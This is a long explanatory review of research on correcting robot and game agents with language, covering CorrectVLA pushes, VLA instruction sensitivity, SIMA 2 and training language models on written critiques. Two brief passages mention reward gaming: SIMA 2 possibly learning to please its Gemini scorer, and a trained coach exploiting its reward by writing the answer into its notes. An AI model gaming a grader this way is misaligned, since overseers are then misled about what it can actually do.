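The coach never types a size as a number. "Slightly" stands for 0.3 to 0.5 of the largest step the controller allows, "more" for 0.5 to 0.8 and "much" for 0.8 to 1.0. GPT-5 mini picks a value within the range. For each dimension d, the system adds up the clauses that concern it and applies the total, δ, to the VLA's action:

δ(t, d) = Σ wₖ φₖ(t)

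corrected action = VLA's action + δ

Here wₖ is the signed size of clause k, and φₖ rises from 0 at the start of the time window to 1, then returns to 0 at the end.

Suppose GPT-5 mini chooses w = −0.6 and φ peaks halfway through the window. The push is −0.3 at 1.25 seconds, −0.6 at 1.5 seconds and zero at 2 seconds. If the VLA's own vertical command at 1.5 seconds is −0.1, the robot receives −0.7. The push averages −0.3 over the second, so a controller that takes 20 steps per second, each of up to 1 centimetre, would add about 6 centimetres of downward movement. If the coach wrote "in 1 to 1.5 seconds" instead, the push would last half as long and add only about 3 centimetres. The VLA keeps responding to its camera images during the push and may undo part of it.

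In one simulated task, π0.5 had to put a black bowl in the top drawer, but it got stuck at the drawer until time ran out after 13.3 seconds. The correction was "down, more, 0.0–0.5 s", and π0.5 then finished the task unaided. Putting a mug into a microwave needed two clauses, "forward a little, down a little", both between 2.6 and 2.8 seconds. Most tasks needed one or two clauses, and none needed more than five.

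The 2004 soccer system also added a fixed amount to what a learner had computed, but only while a rule's condition held. CorrectVLA applies its correction at a set time, so if the robot reaches the drawer half a second late, the push comes half a second too early.

### Four ways to fail

To find out which failures a push could fix, Kwon and colleagues tested two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, in LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. Both had trained on the same 40 tasks. The test used 90 others, with new instructions but familiar kinds of scene. OpenVLA-OFT failed at least once on 73 of the 74 different instructions, and π0.5 on 60. One annotator reviewed the failures and gave each failing instruction one label per model.

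| Kind of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Asked for the middle bowl in a row, the robot takes the one in the middle of the camera image | 47% | 50% |
| Perception | Asked for the milk, it takes a can | 25% | 22% |
| Execution | It reaches the right object but moves too far, not far enough, or with the wrong force | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | It completes one step and abandons the next | 5% | 7% |

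Whether an error counts as a misunderstanding or a perception failure depends partly on the instruction. If the robot takes the wrong object, the error is a misunderstanding when the instruction identified the object by its position, and a perception failure when it named the object. The shares of these errors are very similar for the two models, but the models had the same training tasks and the same annotator.

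Kwon and colleagues think CorrectVLA can fix only execution failures, because in those the robot already has the right target and plan and needs only to move a little differently. A coach who sees the robot take the wrong bowl would naturally say "the other bowl", but none of the four items can represent an object, so the translation drops the part of the sentence that matters. The two-dimensional vectors in the mazes had the same weakness. The table shows roughly how much it matters, since more than three-quarters of each model's failing instructions involved a wrong target or an abandoned plan.

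However, this boundary is partly an assumption. In simulation, the researchers wrote corrections only for execution failures, so they did not test whether a push to the left could bring the gripper to the correct bowl. It might, if the bowls always stood in roughly the same places. It is hard to express "the other bowl" as a push chosen in advance, but a person who can see the bowls could steer the robot to the correct one live, as people did with blocks in Chan and Kao's test.

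### Telling the robot in words instead

A VLA already accepts text, so the obvious alternative is to add the correction to its instruction. Park, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), using simulated tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. A VLM watched each failed attempt and wrote a correction, and the robot tried again from the same starting position. Three general-purpose VLAs recovered from 12.8% of 390 failures. The content of the corrections made almost no difference, since the robots still recovered from 11.8% when the researchers reversed them, so that "up" became "down".

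Retrying with the original instruction and a new random seed recovered 28.2%. That comparison is less fair because the corrected attempts kept the old seed, which probably made them more likely to repeat the failed movement.

Park and colleagues suspect that robots follow corrections poorly because of their training data. A typical recording has one instruction throughout, which teaches a model what task the words refer to but not how words should alter a movement. When the researchers trained the models on a separate sentence for each part of a recording, the robots moved in the corrected direction about 84% of the time, up from about 53%, where chance is 50%. The improvement was narrow, since in a task with an invisible barrier, every successful attempt went over the barrier even though the instruction specified which side to approach from.

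The words that name the task can have surprisingly little effect too. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reworded the instructions for ten VLAs, sometimes awkwardly (a plate became "the flat surface used for holding food"). Success rates fell by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. OpenVLA-OFT was among the least affected, dropping from 97.1% to 81.5%, which might suggest it understood the new wording.

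The researchers then deleted the instructions, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on tasks that involved putting groceries in a basket. When they asked for a different item from the same scene, success fell almost to zero across the models they tested. In one case the instruction said butter, but the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had originally learned to do in that scene. A robot may therefore cope well with reworded instructions because it ignores them.

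Results for different groups of tasks support this explanation. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of the grocery tasks, but in only 53.2% of the tasks in a group that all share one scene, so the camera image can't show which task the user wants.

In other cases a single word matters far too much. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, searched for small changes in wording with large effects on π0.5 and its predecessor, π0:

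| Model | Successful wording | Unsuccessful wording |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove": 100% | "switch on the hot plate": 2% |
| π0.5 | "fire up the stove": 100% | "turn on the stove": 6% |
| π0 | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge": 69% | The same without "purple": 8% |

These are extreme examples from a large search, and some of the smaller differences will be due to chance. But the version of π0 tested had already been trained on varied wordings to reduce this problem.

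VLAs both ignore their instructions and depend on single words, which seems contradictory. Watts and Cui suggest that π0.5 responds to language only where its training taught it to. On tasks it had trained on, convoluted wording cut success from 97% to 47%. On other tasks, it succeeded about half the time whatever the wording. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) adds that an altered instruction can make a robot perform another task it was trained on instead of the one requested. In such cases, the instruction serves more to select a stored movement than to describe what to do.

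Robots' sensitivity to wording is a practical problem for non-experts. Watts and Cui showed videos of 12 tasks to acquaintances aged 11 to 85 and asked how they would request each one. The robot-control model π0 succeeded 23.0% of the time with these requests and 36.1% with the standard instructions, although there was only one standard instruction per task. The researchers then had a language model rewrite each request using 10 to 20 rules they had derived from other tasks, such as keeping "plate" rather than changing it to "dish". This raised success by about a fifth, to roughly 28%.

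Newer models generally do better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0.5 at 84.6% and OpenVLA-OFT at 71.4% across all the changes in LIBERO-Plus, including lighting and camera angle. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another recent model succeeded with 83.86% of the reworded instructions, but cautions that this doesn't show it understands every variation in language. Such scores also don't distinguish a model that understands a rewording from one that ignores it.

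A separate component can identify the object. *FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) combines an unchanged VLA with software that finds the object an instruction refers to and checks whether the robot is going for the right one. If it isn't, the software searches again and gives the VLA a new prompt. If the robot has the right target but fails to grasp or place it, a simple controller takes over. On changed tasks, a VLA called OpenVLA never succeeded on its own. With FIT-MAC, it succeeded 87.2% of the time on grocery tasks and 37.8% on tasks that identify objects by their position. Some of this gain must come from the extra controller, and no person gave any corrections. But a signal that identifies objects helps with failures that CorrectVLA doesn't address.

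### What the push recovered

Kwon and colleagues tested CorrectVLA with versions of π0.5, both in simulation and on an xArm7, a real robot arm:

| Test | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 40 familiar tasks | 139 failures in 2,000 attempts | 65 failures recovered |
| Simulation, 90 unfamiliar tasks | 328 failures in 450 attempts | 33 failures recovered |
| Real arm, familiar objects, two conditions | 10 of 30 successes in each | 30 of 30 in each |
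| Real arm, new object | 2 of 30 successes | 24 of 30 |
| Real arm, folding a shirt and stacking boxes | 0 of 30 successes in each | 0 of 30 in each |

On the unfamiliar tasks, the total success rate rose only from 27.1% to 34.4%, because most failures were not execution failures. CorrectVLA recovered about half of the 64 execution failures, even though the researchers had written corrections for only four instructions. It worked best when the robot kept making the same mistake. The robot had failed ten times to put the black bowl in the top drawer, and the correction recovered nine of those attempts. A single correction helped least with closing the drawer, because the robot failed in a different way each time.

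The real arm succeeded in 95.0% of pick-and-place attempts until the researchers moved its base, and then it began to miss its grasps. Each condition in the table consists of three runs of ten attempts. With familiar objects, the robot did well in one run, where the object happened to be in a position covered in training, and succeeded at most twice in each of the others. Someone wrote a new correction for each failing run, and the robot used it for all ten attempts. Writing each one took 40 to 80 seconds. Reaching 30 out of 30 took more than one sentence, but only a few minutes of a person's time and no retraining.

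The researchers tried corrections on only two failures outside the execution category, shirt folding and box stacking. The robot completed at most one step of either task, and no correction enabled it to finish either one.

The simulated results are harder to interpret because Kwon and colleagues did not compare CorrectVLA with simply trying again. Every recovery came on a second attempt with new randomness, and Park and colleagues' robots recovered from more than a quarter of their failures just by retrying. Some of the 65 recoveries on familiar tasks may have been luck.

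### When a correction breaks more than it fixes

In simulation, the researchers normally applied a correction only after an attempt had failed. A robot at home would have to use it from the start, before anyone knew whether it was needed. Its effect on the success rate is then:

change = p × ρ − (1 − p) × β

Here p is the robot's failure rate without the correction, ρ is the share of those failures that the correction turns into successes, and β is the share of successes that it turns into failures.

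Kwon and colleagues measured all three for the mug and the microwave. Without the correction, π0.5 failed 9 of 50 attempts. When they used the correction on all 50, it recovered 5 of the 9 failures but lost 8 of the 41 successes:

0.18 × 0.56 − 0.82 × 0.20 = −0.06

The success rate fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three attempts. This is not strong evidence of harm, because some attempts would have changed from success to failure by chance. But counting only the attempts that failed without the correction, as in the main simulation results, would have shown five recoveries and no losses.

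The real arm used its corrections on every attempt, and they helped a great deal. It had succeeded with the new object only twice in 30 attempts, so there were few successes for the corrections to disrupt. Applying the same correction every time suits a robot that nearly always fails in the same way, for instance because someone has moved its base, but a robot that usually succeeds needs a way to tell when the correction applies.

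### Who can write the corrections

GPT-5 mini could translate a person's sentence into the four items, so Kwon and colleagues also gave it the videos of failures and had it write the corrections itself. Its corrections fixed none of the simulated failures in up to ten attempts. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the value comes from a person's sense of when the robot missed and by how much, not from the language. This may be why Tao and colleagues had much more success with a VLM coach, which only had to name the next step, not judge a distance.

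Tests of a much stronger model also suggest that distances are hard to judge. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots by choosing each gripper position. Its average success rate on a 42-task benchmark was 22.48%, higher than that of any of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. But on tasks that require precision it succeeded only 4.00% of the time, compared with 16.75% for the policy ranked just below it. Even when it seemed to have interpreted a task correctly, it made errors in how high to lift an object or when to correct a movement.

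A result from one small model with a simple prompt is not enough to rule out VLM coaches. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.88%, about a twenty-fifth of GPT-6 Astra's score, so one model's result may not predict another's. Nobody has reported how well GPT-6 Astra writes corrections for CorrectVLA. *Can VLMs Diagnose and Recover from VLA Manipulation Faults?* tests 20 VLMs on related skills. It uses interventions by human experts to estimate the most that good feedback could achieve, an improvement of 13% in LIBERO and 35% on real robots.

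The human side of the comparison is just as limited, because the researchers wrote all the corrections themselves and chose the ranges for "slightly", "more" and "much" after a few trial runs. They could revise a correction that didn't work, although most worked the first time. A newcomer wouldn't know that "more" means over half of the controller's largest step, and might struggle to tell that a fault occurred between 2.6 and 2.8 seconds. The experiment shows that one sentence can contain enough information to correct a robot, but no non-expert has tried to write one.

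### Storing when a correction applies

Kwon and colleagues say that their robot learns nothing. CorrectVLA replays each correction unchanged, so if the robot's base is moved again, someone has to write a new sentence.

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, also leave the VLA unchanged, but they store each correction with a condition for using it. When the robot is about to fail, a person takes over the controls, demonstrates a better movement and explains it, for example with "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". From the recording and the explanation, a VLM writes a cost function:

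cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 otherwise. For the mug, the gate could switch on as the mug approaches the plate, while the correction term grows as the mug tilts. The task term, weighted by λ, favours movements that still make progress. The system uses the moments just before the person took over to determine how much tilt is too much.

On later attempts, the VLA proposes several movements. The system predicts how each would move the mug and the plate, then picks the movement with the lowest penalty. Because the penalty depends on the objects rather than a time window, the correction still applies when the plate is somewhere else or the robot arrives late.

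With five to eight corrections per task, real robots got 61.0% of the way through their tasks on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. Bahety and colleagues' system requires a coach who can steer the robot, which is much more demanding than typing one sentence. It can also choose only from movements that the vision-language-action model (VLA) proposes, whereas CorrectVLA can push the gripper somewhere the VLA would never have sent it.

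## Agents that follow instructions in video games and simulated worlds

Robots may handle corrections badly because a typical training recording contains only one instruction. Varied instructions are easier to collect in video games, where one person can spend hours telling another what to do and mistakes cause no physical damage. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, introduced in 2025, learned partly from recordings of people instructing each other in this way. It plays ordinary games with a keyboard and mouse and accepts requests in everyday language.

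An agent that chops down a tree when a player asks is following an instruction, but it may have learned to do so from thousands of earlier examples. Language used in training can also help an agent learn a task faster, even if nobody speaks to it afterwards. Learning something new from a player, such as which trees to leave standing, is harder because the agent has to understand the explanation and still act on it later.

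### Hundreds of thousands of demonstrations

In 2018, even simple instructions took an enormous number of examples to learn. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues used BabyAI, the grid of objects and doors that Watkins and colleagues later adapted, to measure how many an agent needed before it succeeded 99% of the time. Some agents copied a scripted teacher's demonstrations, while others learned by trial and error from a reward for success:

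| Task in a single room | Demonstrations needed | Attempts needed with reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, among grey boxes | 8,400–12,400 | 15,900–17,400 |
| Go to whichever object the instruction names | 148,500–193,200 | 903,000–1,114,000 |
| Put one object next to another | 244,600–322,700 | 2.2–2.7 million |

Demonstrations of the last task averaged about 12 moves. At one move per second, a person would need more than 800 hours to provide enough of them.

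The agent needed fewer demonstrations when the teacher concentrated on missions it had failed. The easiest task then took fewer than 2,000, but going to a named object still took about 100,000. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that learning would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a person could realistically do the teaching.

On BabyAI's hardest level, which combined mazes, locked doors and chains of commands, agents trained on a million demonstrations succeeded only 77% of the time. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) raised this to 90.4% with small changes to the neural network. The same changes made reinforcement learning up to three times as efficient, still far short of a thousandfold improvement.

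### A failed attempt with a new goal

*ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lets an agent learn from failed attempts, which normally earn no reward. It does this by changing the instruction afterwards, a form of hindsight relabelling. Suppose an agent in a room from the 3D game Doom has the goal "Go to the armor" but walks to a blue torch. A teacher describes what the agent achieved, and the learning algorithm receives the same movements with the goal "Go to blue torch" and a reward of 1. The algorithm also receives copies labelled with goals the agent did not reach, because it needs examples of failure.

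In a room with seven objects, agents succeeded about 80% of the time with these descriptions and 8% without them. The form of the goal mattered most when a task joined two goals with "and". Agents given the goals in words succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 24% for those given an arbitrary code for each goal. Learning about a "green torch" can help with a "blue torch" because the phrases share a word, whereas the codes have nothing in common. Agents given words also succeeded 83% of the time on instructions they had not seen in training.

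Agents learned about as well when the teacher stopped after the first 1% of training. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the method would take a teacher little work. But their teacher was a program that read the game's internal data, and the results come from only two runs per condition. The teacher also described only what had happened, not how to reach a goal, so early in training the agent had to reach a goal by chance before a description could help.

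### Comments, guidance and varied wording

A human teacher would probably also say what to do next. In the study by Xi and colleagues, agents did best with comments on the last move, guidance for the next one and varied wording. The researchers also tested comments and guidance separately, in four worlds:

- HomeGrid, a household grid where the agent finds and moves objects and opens bins
- ALFWorld, a text game about chores such as cleaning an object and putting it away
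- Messenger, a grid where the agent fetches and delivers a message while avoiding enemies
- MetaWorld, where a simulated robot arm puts a wrench on a peg

The agents learned from recordings of an expert program. In most of the worlds, the researchers spoiled some of the expert's moves so that the recordings would contain mistakes and recoveries. During the main tests, GPT-4 acted as the coach and decided whether to speak, what to mention and how to word it. Xi and colleagues would have preferred human coaches but found them too expensive to recruit and supervise.

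The agents' scores are average rewards, and two of the worlds give partial credit for subgoals. In HomeGrid, where finishing a task earns 1, Xi and colleagues also tested each agent with the kind of feedback it had received in training:

| Feedback in training | Score with the same kind of feedback | Score with GPT-4 as coach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.235 | 0.212 |
| Comments on the last move | 0.260 | 0.246 |
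| Guidance for the next move | 0.305 | 0.262 |
| Both, in fixed wording | 0.325 | 0.285 |
| Both, in varied wording | **0.472** | **0.442** |

Guidance helped more than comments, but wording each message in 70 different ways helped most. Agents trained on the varied wording may have found GPT-4 easier to understand, but that can't fully explain their lead, which was almost as large when every agent received familiar feedback. In Messenger, agents trained only on comments or only on guidance, always in fixed wording, did no better than agents trained without language, apparently because they couldn't follow GPT-4's phrasing.

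Comments on mistakes help most when they make the correct action clear. Xi and colleagues forced HomeGrid agents to make particular mistakes, then checked their next action. After a step in the wrong direction, agents trained with comments chose correctly 46.2% of the time, compared with 37.6% for agents trained without language. After a wrong attempt to open a bin, the figures were 24.8% and 23.5%. An agent that has gone the wrong way can turn round, but one that has failed to open a bin still has two options left out of three (pressing the pedal, lifting the lid or grasping the handle).

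Training with language also made a new task easier to learn. Agents that had learned to fetch a message and then deliver it in Messenger received 20 recordings of a task with the order reversed, along with both comments and guidance. On the new task, agents originally trained without language scored 0.27, those trained with comments 0.38, those trained with guidance 0.46, and those trained with both 0.61. This is good evidence that language can speed up learning, but the agents learned the new task from an expert's recordings rather than from someone explaining it.

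The agents did not depend on constant coaching. When tested without any feedback, agents trained with varied language did about as well as agents trained without language, and better in some worlds. Even when given misleading feedback, they did no worse than the agents trained without language.

### From the screen to the keyboard

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) avoids part of BabyAI's problem by starting with a model that can already interpret a great deal of language. It builds the agent on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model. The agent receives recent images from the screen, the user's messages and the text it has already produced, but has no access to the game's hidden data.

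The agent's output is also text, in a fixed format that ordinary software converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. The agent can also write a reply to the user or a line of private reasoning, which then becomes part of its input. By the definition used for robots, SIMA 2 is a vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls a keyboard and mouse instead of a robot arm.

Most of the training data came from paid participants playing games, in two arrangements that Google DeepMind (2024) had already used for the first SIMA. Some people played freely, then watched the recording and described what they had done. Others worked in pairs, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Free play produces more natural behaviour, but the players were not acting on the descriptions they later gave. In the paired recordings, the instruction always comes before the action,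 as it does when someone uses the finished agent.

The researchers divided the recordings into short pieces with one instruction each and trained the model to produce the player's key presses and mouse movements. They mixed in Gemini's ordinary training data to preserve the model's other abilities. Because the recordings didn't contain the players' reasoning, a larger model, Gemini Pro, wrote reasoning and dialogue to fit a small number of good examples. Some of these examples included moments with no action, so that the agent would learn to stop when it had finished.

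The agent then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a starting point, an instruction and a program that checked the result. For example, the agent might start near some trees, be told to gather wood and receive a reward once it had done so. People had suggested many of the tasks after exploring the area around a starting point.

### What the language model adds

The first SIMA learned its vocabulary from the labels on recorded play, so it could follow only short, direct instructions. SIMA 2 can follow an instruction to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato" because Gemini connects ripe tomatoes with the color red. It follows instructions in French or Mandarin, although all its game training was in English. A player can also draw on a picture of the game to mark a place or path that is hard to describe.

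To play, an agent needs game training as well as an understanding of language. Without that training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of the automatically judged tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. The training also weakened other skills. SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original Flash-Lite on a coding test, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower on science questions. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, which seems fair for an agent that plays games but less so for one that also has to reason about difficult problems.

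### How often SIMA 2 succeeds

In research environments, a program measured success using the game's internal data. In commercial games, software detected signs of success such as on-screen messages, and some tasks also required the agent to stop promptly after finishing. Five people rated each video for tasks that no program could score.

In games it had trained on, SIMA 2 had roughly double the first SIMA's success rate and came close to that of experienced players, whether humans or automatic systems judged the results. A news article, *Google’s SIMA 2 agent uses Gemini to reason and act*, reports success rates on complex tasks of 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people. If those figures come from the same tests, SIMA 2 succeeded a little over 60% of the time.

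Earlier figures are not directly comparable with those for SIMA 2, because the SIMA Team made the tests harder for it. *One Agent, Many Environments* reports that in the original tests, human judges scored the first SIMA at 34% in the space game No Man's Sky and people at 60%.

The time limits also lowered the human scores. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and players failed because they weren't paying attention yet or the connection lagged. They did better with no limit. SIMA 2 was nearly as good as people at handling objects but weaker at gathering resources and fighting.

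The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 and the first SIMA in two unfamiliar games, ASKA (where players build a Viking village) and Minecraft (where the test covered 50 kinds of task). SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by over 10%, apparently meaning percentage points, in each game. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least some attempts at 26 kinds of task, while the first SIMA did so for only two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders.

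People who had never played these games succeeded on about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person playing such a game for the first time. This standard is low because the figures cover only people's first attempts. The team found that a person could learn a game's basic rules and layout within two or three tasks, whereas SIMA 2 needs further training to make a lasting improvement.

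### Practice without people

The SIMA Team also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without more human demonstrations:

1. A Gemini model looks at the game and gives SIMA 2 a task that should be possible from there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores it from 0 to 100, taking off points for unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The researchers train SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

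The researchers set the scoring rules by comparing the model's scores with people's choices between pairs of attempts. They first tried the method on a fixed list of tasks, without the model that sets tasks. At first, SIMA 2 got a successful score on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people with hours of experience in ASKA.

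The same model scored SIMA 2 during training and judged this improvement, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what that model scores highly. A separate test in ASKA is more convincing. After practising with the full system, SIMA 2 followed a person's instructions through the early stages of the game and built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than it had before. The model that set the practice tasks had detected that SIMA 2 used ASKA's crafting menu poorly and had set more tasks involving it.

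SIMA 2 also practised in lifelike scenes produced by Genie 3, a model that generates worlds users can explore. Practice in city scenes improved its scores on most tasks in natural scenes, such as finding a red mushroom. Google DeepMind has since released a successor to Genie 3. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, say it adds sound and more advanced physics.

In this kind of practice, language is used only to tell SIMA 2 what to attempt, and a numerical score measures how well it did. SIMA 2 learns new skills without a coach explaining techniques or correcting its mistakes.

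### Finishing Minecraft without a screen

A newer Google DeepMind project got much further in Minecraft by having agents write programs to control their characters. Claudel (2026), in *Des agents IA de Google DeepMind ont bouclé Minecraft en 27 heures*, reports that four agents based on Gemini 4 finished the game in 27 hours, on easy difficulty and after 605 deaths. They wrote 2,783 programs and never saw the screen or pressed a key. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* gives an estimated cost of $520.

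This is a far greater achievement in Minecraft than completing short tasks, but the agents avoided much of what makes the game hard for SIMA 2. *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes Julian Togelius, a professor at NYU, who calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode". The four agents also had no human help, so their success doesn't show how well a person could coach them.

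### What a player can change by talking

A player can redirect SIMA 2 at any point, ask it about something in the game or give it several steps at once. In The Gunk, an adventure game it had not trained on, a player's instructions guided it through the first 15 to 20 minutes. The player didn't have to explain every control. When SIMA 2 had to clear slime, it worked out from the on-screen prompts that it should hold down the left mouse button.

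Standing instructions are harder because SIMA 2, on its own, generally acts on the immediate request and makes little use of what the user said earlier. Its memory is short because a longer one would slow its reactions. The SIMA Team therefore added Gemini Pro, which periodically looks at the recent video, gives SIMA 2 its next instruction and writes a summary for itself to read the next time. With Gemini Pro, the agent could follow the instruction "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you", going left when the player then said "Go right".

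The summary keeps a rule available after SIMA 2's short memory would have lost it, but it doesn't change the policy. The SIMA Team describes no method for saving a player's rules for another session or training on what players say. A player who wants certain trees left standing would have to say so again in the next game, unless a developer saved the summary or trained the agent on the conversation. The paired recordings are already in a suitable form for training because they match one person's instructions with the actions that followed.

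It is also unclear how well newcomers would do. Paid participants supplied much of the training language, but they had tutorials on the games and on giving instructions. Google DeepMind first offered SIMA 2 to a small group of academics and game developers, and the SIMA Team reports no study of ordinary players trying to teach it.

Longer memory is now a research goal in itself. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described plans to use EVE Online, a space game where players' decisions have lasting consequences, to study agents that learn continuously and plan over months or years.

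## Language models trained on written feedback

SIMA 2 can lose a player's rule once the rule drops out of its short memory, and chatbots have a similar limit. A user who writes "no, shorter" usually gets a shorter answer, with no need for a parser, but the long answers return in the next conversation. For the comment to have a lasting effect, training has to change the model's weights so that it gives the shorter answer without being asked.

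In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word).

### Learning from a critique that won't be there later

Song and colleagues have a model answer a question, read a written critique and try again. The critic is present only during training, so they measure success by the model's first answer. In their notation, x₀ is the question, y₀ the first answer, c₀ the critique and y₁ the revised answer. They propose two training methods.

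Self-distillation trains the model to produce the revised answer from the question alone, much as the maze agents learned to copy coached moves without the advice. Each update changes the weights in this direction:

A × ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀), where A = R(y₁) − average reward of the first answers

The ∇ term is the change that would make the revised answer more likely, and A sets its size and sign. Suppose the model gets two of eight attempts at a puzzle right, so the average reward is 0.25. A correct revision has A = 0.75 and becomes more likely, while a wrong one has A = −0.25 and becomes less likely.

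Reinforcement learning for language models would normally subtract the average reward of the revisions instead. This would work poorly with good critiques, because when all eight revisions are correct, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. If revisions are right 95% of the time, this happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight.

Feedback modelling trains the model to predict the critique. It adds a second loss to ordinary reinforcement learning:

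loss = −log π(c₀ | x₀, y₀)

Song and colleagues argue that predicting critiques helps, even though it doesn't itself produce a better answer, because a critique gives the model something to learn from even when every attempt fails. In a simplified setting, they show that a model learning from reward alone needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to find out which way to change its weights, where ε is its success rate. Their model initially solved 0.1% of one type of puzzle, which would mean about a thousand attempts, but every attempt would come with a critique.

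The two methods may also work well together. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) combines similar methods and finds that each strengthens the other, although its feedback comes from software rather than people.

### A missed path

One of the tasks is to find the shortest path from S to G without crossing an x:

```
S . . . x .
. . x . . x
. . x . . .
. G . . x .
x . . . . x
```

In its first answer, the model moved one square right, wrongly concluded that it couldn't go down from there, and declared the puzzle "infeasible". The critique pointed out that the square below was open, listed the remaining squares on the way to G, and recommended checking all four directions from every square. The revised answer, "right, down, down, down", was correct.

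The two methods turn this exchange into different training examples:

| Method | What the model receives | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | The puzzle alone | The revised solution, ending in the four moves |
| Feedback modelling | The puzzle and the "infeasible" answer | The critique |

The revision prompt tells the model to write a fresh solution and not to mention the critique. Otherwise, self-distillation could teach it to refer to comments that nobody has made.

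This exchange took place at training step 156. A model trained with reward alone got stuck answering "infeasible" to every puzzle. By step 616, the model trained with critiques could find a seven-move route on its first attempt. But the critique above included the whole route, so it was closer to a demonstration than to the kind of remark most people would make.

### What the critiques added

All of this feedback came from the critic, Qwen3-235B, a language model about 30 times as large as the learner, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how well the learner's first answers did once the critic was removed. The ordinary reinforcement-learning method was GRPO, which scores several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average.

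| Task | Before training | GRPO, reward only | GRPO with critiques | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | **88.0%** |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | **97.8%** |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | **90.5%** |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | **56.7%** |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | **8.8%** | 8.3% |
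| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | **8.80** | 8.40 |

The gains on two of the puzzles are very large. On Binary Matrix, having critiques in the conversation was almost enough by itself. The maths gains are much smaller, and the three-point improvement on AIME is about one problem out of 30. Another method, Feedback Descent, which searches for better text without changing the weights, scored 8.25 on the stories but barely beat the untrained model on the puzzles.

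Some of the benefit may come from the critic's greater knowledge. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained directly on Qwen's own solutions, which would have helped separate the value of criticism from the value of a stronger teacher. But the content of the critiques did matter. Self-distillation worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced them with a sentence saying only whether the model's answer was correct.

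Comments also seem to help more when they refer to a particular step. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared training on reference solutions with training on model-written critiques that followed the trained model's reasoning step by step. The critiques led to scores 5.27 points higher than the reference solutions did, and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. They mainly changed the tokens where the reasoning went wrong, whereas a reference solution may take a different approach from the start.

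Cursor, a coding software company, uses a similar idea in a commercial product. According to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a coding model may make hundreds of valid tool calls and one call to a tool that doesn't exist, and that one mistake hardly affects its final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to act without the hint as it would with it. Cursor constructs the hints itself and doesn't report how much they improved the model.

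### Training the coach instead

If models are going to write the comments, they can also learn to write better ones. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, train one model to coach another, the solver, whose weights never change. The coach reads the solver's attempt at a problem and writes short notes on what went wrong, what was worth keeping and what to try next. The solver then answers with the notes in its input:

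reward for the coach = 1 if the solver's new answer is correct, otherwise 0

The coach writes eight sets of notes for each attempt, and GRPO trains it to write notes like the most successful ones. An accurate diagnosis gets no reward if the solver can't use it.

When the solver retries the same problem, a coach could exploit this reward by solving the problem itself and putting the answer in its notes. The researchers also tried rewarding the coach for the solver's results on seven or eight other problems. In two text games with hidden rules, notes from coaches trained this way transferred much better to new games. In maths, there was little to transfer because each question already contains everything the solver needs.

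The table shows the solver's accuracy on the same problem. In self-refinement, the solver reads its own first attempt and tries again without a coach.

| Solver and task | First answer | Self-refinement | Untrained coach | Trained coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, FrozenLake (game) | 7.4% | 36.5% | 23.4% | **65.4%** |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban (game) | 3.8% | 10.6% | 7.6% | **23.6%** |
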